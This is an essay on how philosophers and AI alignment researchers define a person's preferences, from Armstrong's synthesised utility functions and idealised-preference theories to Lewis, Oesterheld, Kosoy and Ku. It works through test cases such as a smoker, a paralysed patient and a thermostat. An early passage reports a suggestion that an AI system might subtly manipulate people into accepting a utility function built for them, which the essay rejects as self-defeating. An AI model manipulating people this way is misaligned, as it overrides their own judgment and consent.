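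Another reader pointed out that once we have chosen a method and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. Armstrong largely accepted this, and said it was one reason he wrote of *synthesising* a utility function rather than learning it. If so, when two methods give the smoker opposite preferences, we can only judge which method serves a purpose better, not which is right about him. Carnap thought we should judge any explicatum this way.

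The person may reject the utility function constructed for her. Armstrong expects that if an AI system told people what they really prefer, many would answer "no!" simply because they dislike being told. He suggests involving them in the construction, and adds that if the utility function seemed safe, we might want the AI system to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. This would defeat the purpose of the definition, since the utility function would become accurate only because the system had changed the person.

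Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for a utility function at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some of a person's values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. Armstrong's method would give an answer even for someone who can't compare losing the pyramids with losing the panda. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that contradictory values are relatively easy to deal with and that missing ones are the hard problem. In his example, an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, and people have to decide whether to resist a tyrant or wait for the next election. They may have no preference yet, because the situation fits neither of the categories they are used to.

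### From synthesis to extrapolation

Armstrong's later work focused on this last problem. In 2022 he co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to study what happens to goals when the concepts behind them stop working. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a program that learns to tell happy faces from sad ones. Each training picture also has the word "happy" or "sad" written on it, and the word always matches the face. When the two stop matching, the program should detect that its goal could now mean more than one thing, and list the possible meanings.

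Fortune (2023) reported a test of this idea in a video game called CoinRun. The company's program had learned to move to the lower right, and needed 50 examples with the coin in other places to learn that the real goal was the coin. Armstrong said he saw good progress with half as many. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the real goal. When a person faces a new kind of situation, there may not yet be an answer for a program to find.

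The company's supporters made strong claims for the approach. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI alignment requires it, and *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* says a version of it is also almost sufficient. One reader complained that the announcement never explained what the new idea was. Armstrong was more cautious in his AXRP interview. He said his mathematical theory of how concepts change was so general that he could easily construct cases where extrapolation succeeds and cases where it fails. He thought he would now learn more from experiments than from theory.

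He also said that human value has no "true essence" to discover, and that an old concept can have more than one successor. His example was the everyday idea of hot and cold, which led to both the physicist's concept of temperature and the scientific study of how warm things feel. If preference is like this, it is a mistake to search for a single correct synthesis.

### What a person would want under better conditions

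Other definitions correct the person's preferences instead of assembling them from parts. They have this general form:

A person has an *idealised preference* for A over B if and only if she would prefer A to B under conditions C.

The word "prefer" appears on both sides of the definition, so anyone using the definition still needs an account of ordinary preference, usually one based on mental states. The conditions C determine what the definition adds.

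In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished between a person's *manifest* preferences, which we see in her behaviour, and her *true* preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He wanted to base social decisions on true preferences, but he excluded antisocial ones, such as those arising from sadism or envy, however well informed.

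In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her, free of errors in reasoning, would want her actual self to want. This can differ from what the informed version would want for herself, since someone who knows everything has no reason to want the guidebook that an ordinary tourist needs. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

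The philosopher David Lewis gave a definition of value in 1989 that relies more on imagination than on information. He held that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who wishes he didn't desire a drug can therefore desire it without valuing it. On his definition, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

Harsanyi was looking for a basis for social policy, Railton for an account of a person's good, and Lewis for an account of value. None of them was trying to define what people ordinarily call a preference. Lonnie does prefer milk, and it is useful to say so, for example to explain why he ordered it. The idealised definition replaces a different part of the informal concept, which we use when we say that someone doesn't *really* want what she is asking for.

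### Can one person know enough?

An informed adviser would have to know what living each of two lives is like to judge fully between them. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody can know this at once about all the lives open to her. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society has to offer. An adviser who knows all the alternatives can't also experience what it is like not to know them.

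She could perhaps try the lives one after another. But the early ones would affect how she experienced the later ones, so her ranking might depend on the order. The order would matter less if she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all her memories at the end, but we would then have to explain how she compares the lives. Different ways of recovering the memories might lead to different rankings, and we would have no obvious reason to trust one ranking over another.

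Connie Rosati added in 1995 that the adviser would hardly be the same person as the one being advised. How much someone can appreciate depends on her character. A timid woman may be unable to imagine vividly what is good about a dangerous career, and we would have to make her less timid to give her that ability. It is then unclear why the bolder woman's opinion should settle what the timid one wants.

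Railton's version partly answers the objection, because the adviser is choosing for the actual woman rather than for herself. The adviser knows that the woman is timid and can take this into account, as a good friend would. Sobel answered that the adviser may not be a good friend, because someone with vastly greater abilities might look at her former life the way we would look at life with severe brain damage, and decide that it isn't worth living.

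Rosati proposed another solution in 1996. The conditions should be ones whose results the person would care about when she is thinking roughly as well as people normally can, for instance when she is awake, calm and sober. This gives her some control over who advises her, but it makes the answer depend on her present outlook, which may need correcting.

A more modest reply is to give the adviser only the facts that bear on one comparison. We can find out whether a patient would still choose a treatment after learning its side effects without anyone living through every possible life. This works for treatments, drinks and bus routes, where the person's character can stay the same while she learns, but not for choices such as whether to have a child, because what she would have to learn may change what she cares about. Sobel's and Rosati's objections therefore count against full information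 as a general standard, but not against correcting particular mistakes.

### Writing the reflection down

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A program can't follow an instruction that vague. In 2012 Paul Christiano, who also works on AI, tried to express the idea as a mathematical definition of a utility function. In outline, it goes as follows:

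1. Record how one person's brain responds to a large number of inputs.
2. Define a model of that person as a program that reproduces the recordings, where shorter programs count for more.
3. Define an imaginary situation in which this modelled person has an extremely powerful computer and can think for as long as she needs.
4. The utility function is whatever she finally writes down.

Carrying out these steps would require impossible amounts of computing, but an AI system could reason about the result without doing so, just as we can be confident about some digits of a number without calculating all of it. It could conclude, for example, that the person almost certainly wouldn't write down a utility function that favours killing everyone.

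The definition also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that simplicity can't separate a person's preferences from her errors. Christiano uses simplicity only to predict what she would do, and lets her decide which of her impulses are errors. His normative assumption is that whatever she writes at the end counts as her preferences.

That assumption is open to doubt. The recordings come from ordinary life, so two programs could reproduce them and still predict different behavior after a thousand years of reflection. She might also change in ways she would have rejected at the start. Armstrong warns that people who think for a very long time may drift at random. He also argues, in the Future of Life Institute's interview, against reflecting until all one's preferences are consistent. Very simple preferences are easy to make consistent, so a person can reach that state by losing most of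 what she cared about.

Christiano's procedure does not strictly define her preferences either. She may write down a utility function that takes everyone's interests into account. Such a function could be what we want from an AI system, but it wouldn't tell us whether she prefers tea.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Economists use a less ambitious kind of idealisation when they correct people's choices for errors. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this practice, which they call *preference purification*. They think it presupposes that each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts those preferences.

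They discuss a cafeteria where the position of the food affects what people take. Suppose a customer picks whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. An economist who wants to know his true preference might ask what he would choose with perfect information, attention and self-control. But he may feel more like eating cake when he sees it first. That isn't an error in reasoning, so even with perfect reasoning his choice might still depend on which food is at the front. We therefore can't assume that removing the errors will leave a consistent preference.

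The same criticism applies to AI researchers who divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function corresponds to the inner agent and the planner to the shell.

Daniel Hausman replied in the same year that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in such an agent. If we have evidence that a person was misinformed or distracted, we can use it to estimate what she would otherwise have chosen. This is right about many cases. We can discount the choice of the man with the petrol just by knowing that he thought it was gin, without supposing that a consistent set of preferences about all drinks exists inside him.

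The criticism remains strong where an economist has no independent evidence of a mistake and infers one from the inconsistency alone. The customer's two choices conflict only if the position of the food is irrelevant to what he wants, which is the point in dispute. One solution is to remove the errors we can identify and accept that the remaining preferences may be incomplete or change with the situation. The similarity conditions for preference allow this, since they don't require a complete ranking. Armstrong's solution is to deliberately build a consistent utility function, without claiming that it already existed.

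### The smoker, the patient and the friend

Both kinds of definition allow the smoker to be sincere about wanting to stop. In Armstrong's version, the weights determine what he prefers. On Harsanyi's view, his preference depends on what he would want when calm and well informed. He might still prefer to smoke, since many smokers know the risks and some would accept them after careful thought. The answer can also depend on how he receives the information, such as whether he spends an hour with a cancer patient before or after remembering the pleasure of smoking.

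The paralysed patient has mental models, so he has partial preferences whether or not he can move. This is the clearest advantage over definitions based on choice. A nurse might find out what he prefers if he can answer questions with his eyes or if researchers learn to read the relevant patterns in his brain.

The idealised definition also gives him a preference, but possibly the wrong one. Suppose he prefers the first treatment because he wrongly believes the second is painful. Ordinary speakers would say he prefers the first and is mistaken about the second, but according to the idealised definition, he prefers the second. The nurse needs to know both what he prefers and that he is mistaken. She should correct his belief, but if he still refuses the second treatment, she shouldn't treat her guess about his idealised preference as consent.

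The woman with the distant friend compares a situation in which he flourishes with one in which he doesn't. Neither has to include her finding out, so partial preferences fit her case well in principle. But it is hard to establish that she is making this comparison, because in her past experience his doing well and her hearing about it have mostly gone together. According to Armstrong's agenda, closely correlated symbols make little difference within normal experience, but this case is about the difference between his doing well and her hearing about it.

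Armstrong told AXRP that he strongly believes a program could learn to tell such things apart. He expects that if we train it on videos of happy people and rule out the videos themselves as an explanation, the people in the world will be among the simplest remaining explanations of what the videos have in common. He added that he hadn't proved this.

The woman's case is a problem for the idealised definition if full information includes how her friend is doing, because she would then no longer be someone who never finds out. Railton's adviser avoids this problem, because the adviser can know how he is doing and form a wish on behalf of the woman who doesn't. But Railton is asking what would be good for the woman, and the adviser might want her to stop worrying about someone she can't help. Her actual preference that he flourish would be just as real even if she reacted badly to that advice.

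### How exact these definitions are

To apply the condition "all the relevant facts", we have to decide which facts are relevant, how vividly and in what order the person imagines them, how long she thinks, and which of her traits stay the same. Two nurses with the same notes about a patient could fill in these details differently and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule. In this general form, the idealised definition is less exact than the ordinary concept it replaces. It becomes much more exact if we limit it to a named correction, such as "what he would choose if he knew that the second treatment is painless".

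Christiano fills in nearly all the details, and his definition could in principle be exact. But he has to choose those details, including whose brain to record, what to put in the imaginary room and how to interpret what the person in it writes, and each choice affects the answer. The nurses couldn't use his definition, because neither could work out what the patient would write.

The second half of Armstrong's definition is exact. Given a list of partial preferences, their weights and a rule for combining them, anyone can calculate the utility function and get the same result. The first half, which identifies the partial preferences and their weights, has no such rules. Two researchers could examine the same smoker and disagree about how many comparisons he makes, what they are about and whether his craving should have a weight of 6 or 5. If his other weights stay the same and there is no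 meta-preference, changing that weight from 6 to 5 turns a preference for smoking into a tie.

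## Defining preference from a physical description of the world

Some philosophers and AI researchers have tried to define preference from a description of the world that doesn't label anything as a person, a belief or a choice. It might list only the position of every particle, or the state of every cell in a computer simulation. This is an even less helpful starting point than Armstrong's mental models. The definition has to identify the agents and specify what each of them prefers.

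### Lewis's question about Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing about his mind or what his words mean. The physical facts include how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and how each part of his body would react in other circumstances. Lewis asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means, not how anyone could find this out in practice. He assumed that two physically identical Karls couldn't differ in their beliefs or desires.

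Lewis thought that common sense contains a general theory of persons, which connects beliefs and desires with what people perceive, do and say. Karl's beliefs and desires are whatever assignment best fits this theory. Only platitudes belong in the theory, because adding specialised scientific findings would change the subject. Lewis proposed six principles:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what we would in his place.
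- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he generally wants to say things only when they are true, and expects the same of others.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes.
- Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

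The first two matter most for preference. Lewis was inclined to use only these two to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as one more kind of behaviour, and only then to work out what his words mean.

Rationalisation alone leaves too many possibilities. For example, if Karl's only desire were to make exactly the movements he makes, he would have a good reason for each one. Charity excludes this, because hardly anyone has such a desire. Charity also gives the right answer about the man with the petrol. If he poured his drink from a bottle labelled "gin", we would have believed it was gin in his place, so we ascribe that belief to him instead of a taste for petrol.

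These principles serve as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann later showed to be necessary. Lewis justifies them by arguing that they are part of our concepts of belief and desire. This is convincing for the principle of rationalisation, but the principle of charity can make people seem more like us than they are. For example, if an unconscious patient grew up in a religion that forbids blood transfusions, a crude principle of charity still implies that he wants one, because we would.

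Lewis therefore suggests an improved principle, under which Karl shares our basic values and our way of learning from evidence, and differs from us because his life has given him different evidence. But Lewis admits that upbringing can also change someone's basic values, such as whether he likes raw eel. If we can't tell how from common sense, he says, we have to ignore this effect and not apply the principle too strictly, though he doesn't specify how strictly.

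Several assignments of beliefs and desires may fit the principles equally well because each violates a different principle slightly. Lewis accepts this for cases like the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to believe that two assignments could both fit perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. Philosophers still disagree about whether the physical facts and principles like these are enough to determine what a person believes and desires.

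### Preferences in a grid of cells

Lewis assumed that we already know which part of the world is Karl. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) drops this assumption. Oesterheld wanted an exact version of preference utilitarianism, the moral view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Economists' versions start with a list of agents and their utility functions, but a physical description of the world doesn't include one.

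His model world is a *cellular automaton*, a collection of cells that each have one of a few states and all change at once at each step, according to a fixed rule defined only in terms of cells. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, the cells form a grid, and each is on or off depending on how many of its neighbours were on a step earlier. A *structure* is any finite set of cells with their states at one time, and a *history* gives the state of every cell at every step. A utility function assigns a number to each history.

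Oesterheld asks how we would find out what a strange organism wants. We could put it in different surroundings and see what it brings about. But we shouldn't conclude that it wants to increase disorder, for example, because disorder increases almost everywhere with or without it. We should also be suspicious of very complicated goals. He expresses all this with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. For a structure s and a utility function u:

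P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

The left-hand side is the probability that u is the structure's utility function. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would have chosen this structure. P(u) is the plausibility of u before we look at the structure, which could be higher for functions with shorter descriptions. P(s) makes the probabilities of all the utility functions add up to 1.

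Take a thermostat, and suppose there are only two candidates. The first function gives 1 to histories in which the room stays at 20 degrees and 0 to all others. The second gives 0 to every history, so it represents having no preferences. Let their initial probabilities be 10% and 90%. A designer who wanted a steady temperature might choose this arrangement of metal and wire one time in a thousand, and a designer with no aim one time in a million. The probability of the first function is then:

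0.1 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000001) ≈ 99%

A structure's welfare is the average of what the utility functions assign to the actual history h, weighted by their probabilities:

welfare of s = Σ P(u | s) × u(h), summed over all utility functions u

If the room stays at 20 degrees, the thermostat's welfare is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step to get the total for the world. He doesn't need a separate list of agents, because he expects meaningless structures to get a high probability only for functions that assign the same value to every history, and these functions make no difference when we compare histories.

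The weak point of this definition is the imaginary designer, whose goals can differ from those of the structure itself. Oesterheld says that a physical structure has no "true intentions" for us to discover, so he equates what it wants with what someone who chose it would have wanted. But someone who wanted milk would be quite likely to choose a modern dairy cow, which farmers have bred to give a lot of it, and it doesn't follow that the cow wants to give milk. The formula may work better for people, whose brains contain many parts that would be useless to a designer who didn't share their goals.

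The total also counts overlapping structures separately, such as a person and the same person without one hair. Doubling a utility function doubles its influence on the total, although the doubled function represents the same preferences. Oesterheld sets aside this problem of comparing individuals.

He acknowledges that nobody can compute the total, and that applying it to the real world would require knowing the state of every particle. He also notes that the sum may be infinite or depend on the order of its terms, and that very simple agents with trivial preferences might dominate it. He hasn't fully specified P(u) or P(s | u), and the second seems to require settling what rational choice is, which philosophers dispute. He calls the proposal a first step that further work might revise or discard.

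### Counting how few policies do as well

Many different goals would explain an action equally well, but some of them are much harder to achieve by accident. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy uses this to measure how far something is an agent. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) compares several versions of the measure. In the easiest to calculate, each utility function U gets a score in bits:

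score of U = log₂(1 / p) − K(U)

Here p is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well as the agent's own policy, as measured by U. K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length of its shortest description. We attribute to the agent the utility function with the highest score.

For example, suppose Ana walks through a town and turns left or right at each of seven forks. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible routes, and sixteen of them each end at a different landmark. Ana's turns look irregular, but they take her to one of the landmarks, the café. Listing her seven turns takes 7 bits, while naming one of sixteen landmarks takes 4.

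| What the function rewards | Routes that do at least as well | Bits earned | Description length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the café | 1 in 128 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Making exactly the seven turns she made | 1 in 128 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Ending up anywhere except the café | 128 in 128 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Nothing | 128 in 128 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The second function is contrived to reward whatever Ana did. It fits her walk perfectly, but the bits needed to describe it cancel out the bits it gains for that fit. The last two functions correspond to the anti-rational visitor and the habitual tea drinker, whom behaviour alone could not rule out. They score badly because, under Kosoy's definition, people have only those goals that they are unusually good at achieving. This is another normative assumption, similar to Lewis's principle of rationalisation.

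We can also turn scores into probabilities by making each function's probability proportional to 2 raised to its score. Ana is then 2³ = 8 times as likely to want to reach the café as to want to make those particular turns. If her irregular route had ended at an unremarkable garage door, we might find no description of her goal shorter than the list of turns, and in that case we wouldn't credit her with any preference.

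Ana's choice doesn't have to be perfect. If four of the 128 routes did at least as well as hers, the café function would get 5 bits and still score 1. Similarly, a preference for winning can score high for a chess player who loses her queen, as long as few random policies would play better.

The result depends heavily on how we choose the random policies. In the discussion of *PreDCA*, an introduction to one of Kosoy's AI designs, one reader considered the case where every sequence of actions is equally likely. Describing a person's brain takes a fixed number of bits, but the person keeps making choices. Eventually, a function that rewards acting exactly like a copy of that brain gains more bits than its description takes, and the definition selects this contrived function.

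Another reader answered that this problem disappears if we choose policies by picking computer programs at random, with shorter programs more likely. A program that copies her brain is then picked about as often as its length suggests, so the penalty for the contrived function's complexity again roughly cancels the evidence for it. But simple behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of a preference. A visitor who orders tea every day follows a very short program, so this alone gives almost no evidence that she wants tea. We would also have to see her look for another café when the first has run out of tea.

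Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces log₂(1 / p) with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the agent. Ana's score is still 7 − 4 = 3 if no program for reaching the café is shorter than the list of turns. This version also looks for the agent's beliefs and subtracts the length of their description, so it could in principle explain the man with the petrol.

A reader of Kosoy's agenda pointed out that a program that tries every possible plan and picks the best is short, even if it would take billions of years to run. Because such a short program does so well, the formula may assign few bits to an expert's achievement. Kosoy replied that she was aware of this problem and expected the formula to be only a toy model. A realistic version would count a program's running time as well as its length.

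The formula may also fail to single out one utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two functions, the functions are essentially equivalent. Readers pointed out that if the agent never takes some action, we can change the value a function assigns to whatever follows that action, and the policy remains ideal. She agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested ways to repair it.

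Another difficulty is that real people are far from ideal agents. Kosoy expects to infer a utility function accurately only in the limit of perfect agency. But an AI system can't improve on a perfect agent, and if the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of the AI pursuing it more effectively than the agent does.

To apply this to a physical world, we first need to find the policies in it. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a mathematical operation for determining which computations the universe runs. Roughly, a computation is running if the world would look different had its result been different. For example, if 7 × 8 were 57, a calculator working it out would show 57 instead of 56.

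Kosoy is still developing this programme. She has renamed the AI design twice, from PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation and then to Computational Superimitation, and she describes it as informal in her agenda. According to *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, in January 2026 she advertised for researchers to mentor.

### Adding preferences about what to value

*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, part of June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. For each brain, Ku's definition selects a decision algorithm, a program with beliefs and preferences. The algorithm's parts must correspond to the causal processes in the brain, and it should compress the brain's behaviour as much as possible. Ku adds that it should also be coherent and make the person's choices rational given their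 goals.

This gives a person's present preferences. Ku then corrects them using the person's meta-preferences about what to value and how to decide. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines the person's "rational utility function" as the one their own algorithm would arrive at if it made these decisions better, while avoiding unrelated distortions of their values. To calculate it, we consider many ways the person might develop and give more weight to those that better meet their own standards for deciding.

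If the smoker wishes he didn't want cigarettes, his rational utility function may rank quitting above smoking, even though his present utility function favours smoking. Armstrong's synthesis can give the same result, but it takes the smoker's preferences as input, while Ku's definition is also meant to extract them from his brain.

One reader asked how to tell whether a change is an unrelated distortion of a person's values. Ku's criterion is whether the change results from the person's own decisions about what to value. This rules out changes caused by a blow to the head, but persuasion is harder to judge. If the smoker stops wanting to quit after a friend mocks him, he may have decided this himself, but he may also have given in to pressure.

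Ku has also written much of the definition as computer code, which makes the omissions easier to find. Ku calls the result an initial prototype and presented it again in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021).

### The thermostat, the blink and the patient

Oesterheld's formula can assign a 99% probability to a thermostat wanting a steady temperature. This contradicts the ordinary view that thermostats don't want anything, but he would not regard it as an obvious mistake. He thinks it is very hard to define consciousness or life for every physical system, and prefers to let moral importance vary by degree.

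Kosoy's formula gives a result closer to how people ordinarily talk. Suppose a thermostat has a scale of 100 readings and switches the heating on or off at each. The formula considers programs chosen at random, which makes short programs more likely, and "on below 20 degrees" might take only 10 bits. A function that rewards a steady temperature therefore gets only about 10 bits, and the formula subtracts about as many for describing a goal that mentions 20 degrees, leaving a score near zero. If all 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns were equally likely and only this one kept the room steady, the function would get 100 bits before that subtraction. More generally, Kosoy shows that a machine with few internal states can't score highly.

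A third approach makes the answer relative to a theory of rationality. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) quotes a definition on which something is an "as-if agent" with respect to a particular theory if its effects are roughly rational decisions according to that theory. A thermostat can be an as-if agent under one theory and not under another. It fits Lewis's theory badly, because that theory concerns persons. We could say the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but it has none of the thousands of other beliefs and desires that a person would have.

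The blink is difficult for Lewis because he applies the principle of rationalisation to raw behaviour, his term for bodily movements described without mentioning intentions. A wish to protect his eye would give the man a good reason to blink, so the principle seems to count the blink as a choice. But the man also blinks when an optician gives him eye drops and he is trying hard to keep his eyes open. If we treat blinks as choices, we then have to assign him contradictory desires, so the best assignment will probably treat them as reflexes. Lewis also offers a second version of the principle, which applies only to intentional actions.

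On Oesterheld's definition, an eyelid and its nerves could count as a structure that wants to keep dust out, since someone with that aim might well choose them. Kosoy's formula gives the reflex by itself almost no score, as with the thermostat. But if we apply the formula to everything the man does, his blinking counts as slight evidence that he wants healthy eyes, because it makes him slightly better at keeping them healthy. He probably does want healthy eyes, but the blink doesn't express that wish, and a formula that evaluates his whole policy at once can't distinguish behavior that expresses a wish from behavior that merely serves it.

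If we look only at movements, the paralysed patient's policy is to do nothing. A very short program can produce this policy, so Kosoy's formula can't assign many bits to any utility function, and we would conclude that he has no preference between the treatments. But Kosoy intends "policy" to cover more than visible behaviour. If the patient's brain still forms plans, we could count these as his policy, provided we can say what they would achieve if his body carried them out. Oesterheld's formula has a similar problem, because a designer who wanted him to get the first treatment would be unlikely to choose a body that can't ask for it. Ku's definition should attribute a preference to him, since it requires the algorithm to match the processes inside his brain.

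Lewis (1983) has the clearest answer. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* revises his original question because it considered Karl in isolation. Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. If a defect in one calculator stopped this state from having its normal effects, we would still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state means in calculators of this kind.

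In the same way, the patient prefers the first treatment if his brain is in the state that, in people generally, is a preference for that treatment, even though in him that state can't lead to any movement. A researcher could in principle learn to recognise such states in people who can speak, and then look for them in the patient.

This makes one person's preferences depend partly on other people. Lewis admits that a person's mental states seem to be their own, whatever happens in anyone else, and offers his view as a compromise. The view also requires us to decide which kind the patient belongs to. If an injury has reorganised his brain, the best interpretation of human beings in general may differ from the best interpretation of people with that injury. Lewis accepts that what such a person prefers may then be indeterminate.

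### Can anyone calculate the answer?

Lewis's definition is the least exact of the four. His principles can conflict, and he gives no weights for balancing them, so two interpreters who know every physical fact about Karl could still disagree. Oesterheld's equations don't give an answer until somebody chooses the probabilities. Kosoy's formula defines a score once we specify a programming language, the possible actions and observations, and how to choose random policies.

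But nobody can calculate Kosoy's score in general. To show that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run for ever and no general method can tell us which. Writing down a description of U often gives an upper limit for K(U), but we can't be sure that no shorter description exists. A reader in the *PreDCA* discussion suggested that an AI system could make increasingly well-informed guesses instead. Two nurses using the formula this way could agree on every rule and still make different guesses about the patient.

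*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) offers a more practical measure for simpler settings. It defines how far a system's behaviour serves a given utility function, or any utility function in a chosen set. It also provides algorithms for computing this and tests them in small experiments. However, the measure applies to causal models and decision problems that somebody has already set up, so it doesn't start from a bare physical description.

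The choice of programming language also affects the answer, as it did in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity. Suppose the route Ana took leads to a building with both a café and a bookshop. In one language, "café" takes 4 bits and "bookshop" takes 6, so we conclude that she wanted the café. In another, the lengths are reversed, so we conclude that she wanted the bookshop, even though nothing about Ana has changed.

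More evidence often solves this problem. Translating between two given languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits. If Ana later walks to ten cafés that don't sell books, the café function will gain far more bits than the bookshop function, and a 2-bit difference in description length won't matter. For this reason, Kosoy expects the inferred function to be fairly stable for strongly agentic systems, but not for a rock.

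Behaviour does little to distinguish two goals that almost always lead to the same actions. Another reader of *PreDCA* compared happiness measured by certain chemicals in the brain with a richer kind of happiness that a brain in a vat wouldn't have. People's ordinary behaviour serves both about equally well, and the chemical version is probably shorter to describe. The formula would therefore favour the chemical version, although many people would be horrified to end up in the vat. If the language used for the descriptions had a short word for the richer kind, the formula would favour that instead.

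## When a definition fits the clear cases and still misses the concept

A definition can fit everything we observe and still pick the wrong goal, as the example of the two kinds of happiness shows. It can likewise get all eight test cases right and still misrepresent preference.

For example, under what we can call the *interview definition*, a person prefers A to B if and only if she would say so when asked, provided she was able to answer. This definition gives the ordinary verdict in every clear case. The visitor says she prefers tea, and the man with the petrol says he would rather drink nothing. The guest can explain why she left the last apple, and the smoker can answer either way. The paralysed patient would name a treatment if he could speak, and the woman would say she wants her friend to flourish. The man who blinked would say he didn't mean anything by it, and the thermostat can't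 answer. But the definition still misses the concept, because what people say is only evidence of what they prefer.

A definition can fit the clear cases and still miss the concept for several reasons. Other definitions may fit those cases equally well but disagree about the rest. The definition may classify the clear cases correctly for the wrong reason. Or people may start aiming at what it measures, creating cases that nobody considered when checking it.

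### Definitions that agree on every clear case

Armstrong describes a program that learns to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. We could describe it as recognising cats or as recognising black things. Both descriptions fit the training pictures, where every cat is black and everything black is a cat. To find out which description is better, we have to show the program a white cat or a black dog.

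Armstrong takes the same approach to an example of Quine's. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", or "there will be a storm tonight" if the speaker thinks rabbits are an omen. Further observation can count against the storm, because rabbits also run past on evenings that stay calm. But it can't separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part" in this way, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached parts of one. Armstrong concludes that if no situation the speaker would ever meet separates the two meanings, they are synonyms for him. In a very strange situation the speaker's answer might separate them, but we couldn't tell whether he had meant that all along or was extending the word to something new.

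Healthy adults ordering breakfast mostly choose what they think is better, enjoy it more, and say so when asked. If we test definitions of preference only on these people, ones based on choice, judgment, enjoyment and self-report will all fit.

When two definitions disagree about a new case, we have to check how speakers classify it. Anyone would call a white cat a cat, so a definition that excluded it was wrong from the start, and our list of cases was too short to reveal the error. Speakers are less sure how to apply some other words, such as Armstrong's example, "natural". A tree is natural and a sword isn't, but it's unclear whether the word applies to a cow produced by centuries of breeding, or to an identical cow made by genetic engineering. The informal concept has no firm answer for these cases, so a definition that settles them doesn't misrepresent it.

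Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to an unfamiliar case, such as using pigs in medical experiments, but that we may still care a great deal about extending it in a way we would endorse. He adds that unusual cases often matter less. Someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, because it lacks most of what makes life valuable to her. But the paralysed patient is unusual only in that he can't move or speak, and his preference between two treatments matters as much as anyone's.

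### The right verdict for the wrong reason

In 1936, Tarski defined what it means for a conclusion to follow logically from premises. In the version that logicians now use, a conclusion follows if it is true in every *model* in which the premises are all true. A model consists of a set of objects and an interpretation, which assigns objects to names and other non-logical words. For example, "Tom is an animal" follows from "Tom is a cat" and "All cats are animals", because no reinterpretation of "Tom", "cat" and "animal" makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A sentence is *logically true* if it is true in every model.

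The philosopher John Etchemendy argued in *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990) that this definition fails to capture the concept. MacFarlane (2000), in *What is Modeled by Truth in All Models?*, reconstructs his main argument, which uses a sentence in logical symbols. If we read it as a claim about one person's strict preferences, it goes like this:

If her strict preferences are transitive, and she doesn't strictly prefer anything to itself, then there is something to which she strictly prefers nothing.

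This has to be true if there are finitely many things. We can start with any of them and keep moving to something she prefers. Transitivity prevents us from returning to anything we have already left, so we eventually have to stop. But if there are infinitely many things, the sentence can be false. Someone who always prefers a larger sum of money has no favourite sum. The sentence is therefore not logically true, and Tarski's definition gives the same result, because some models contain infinitely many objects.

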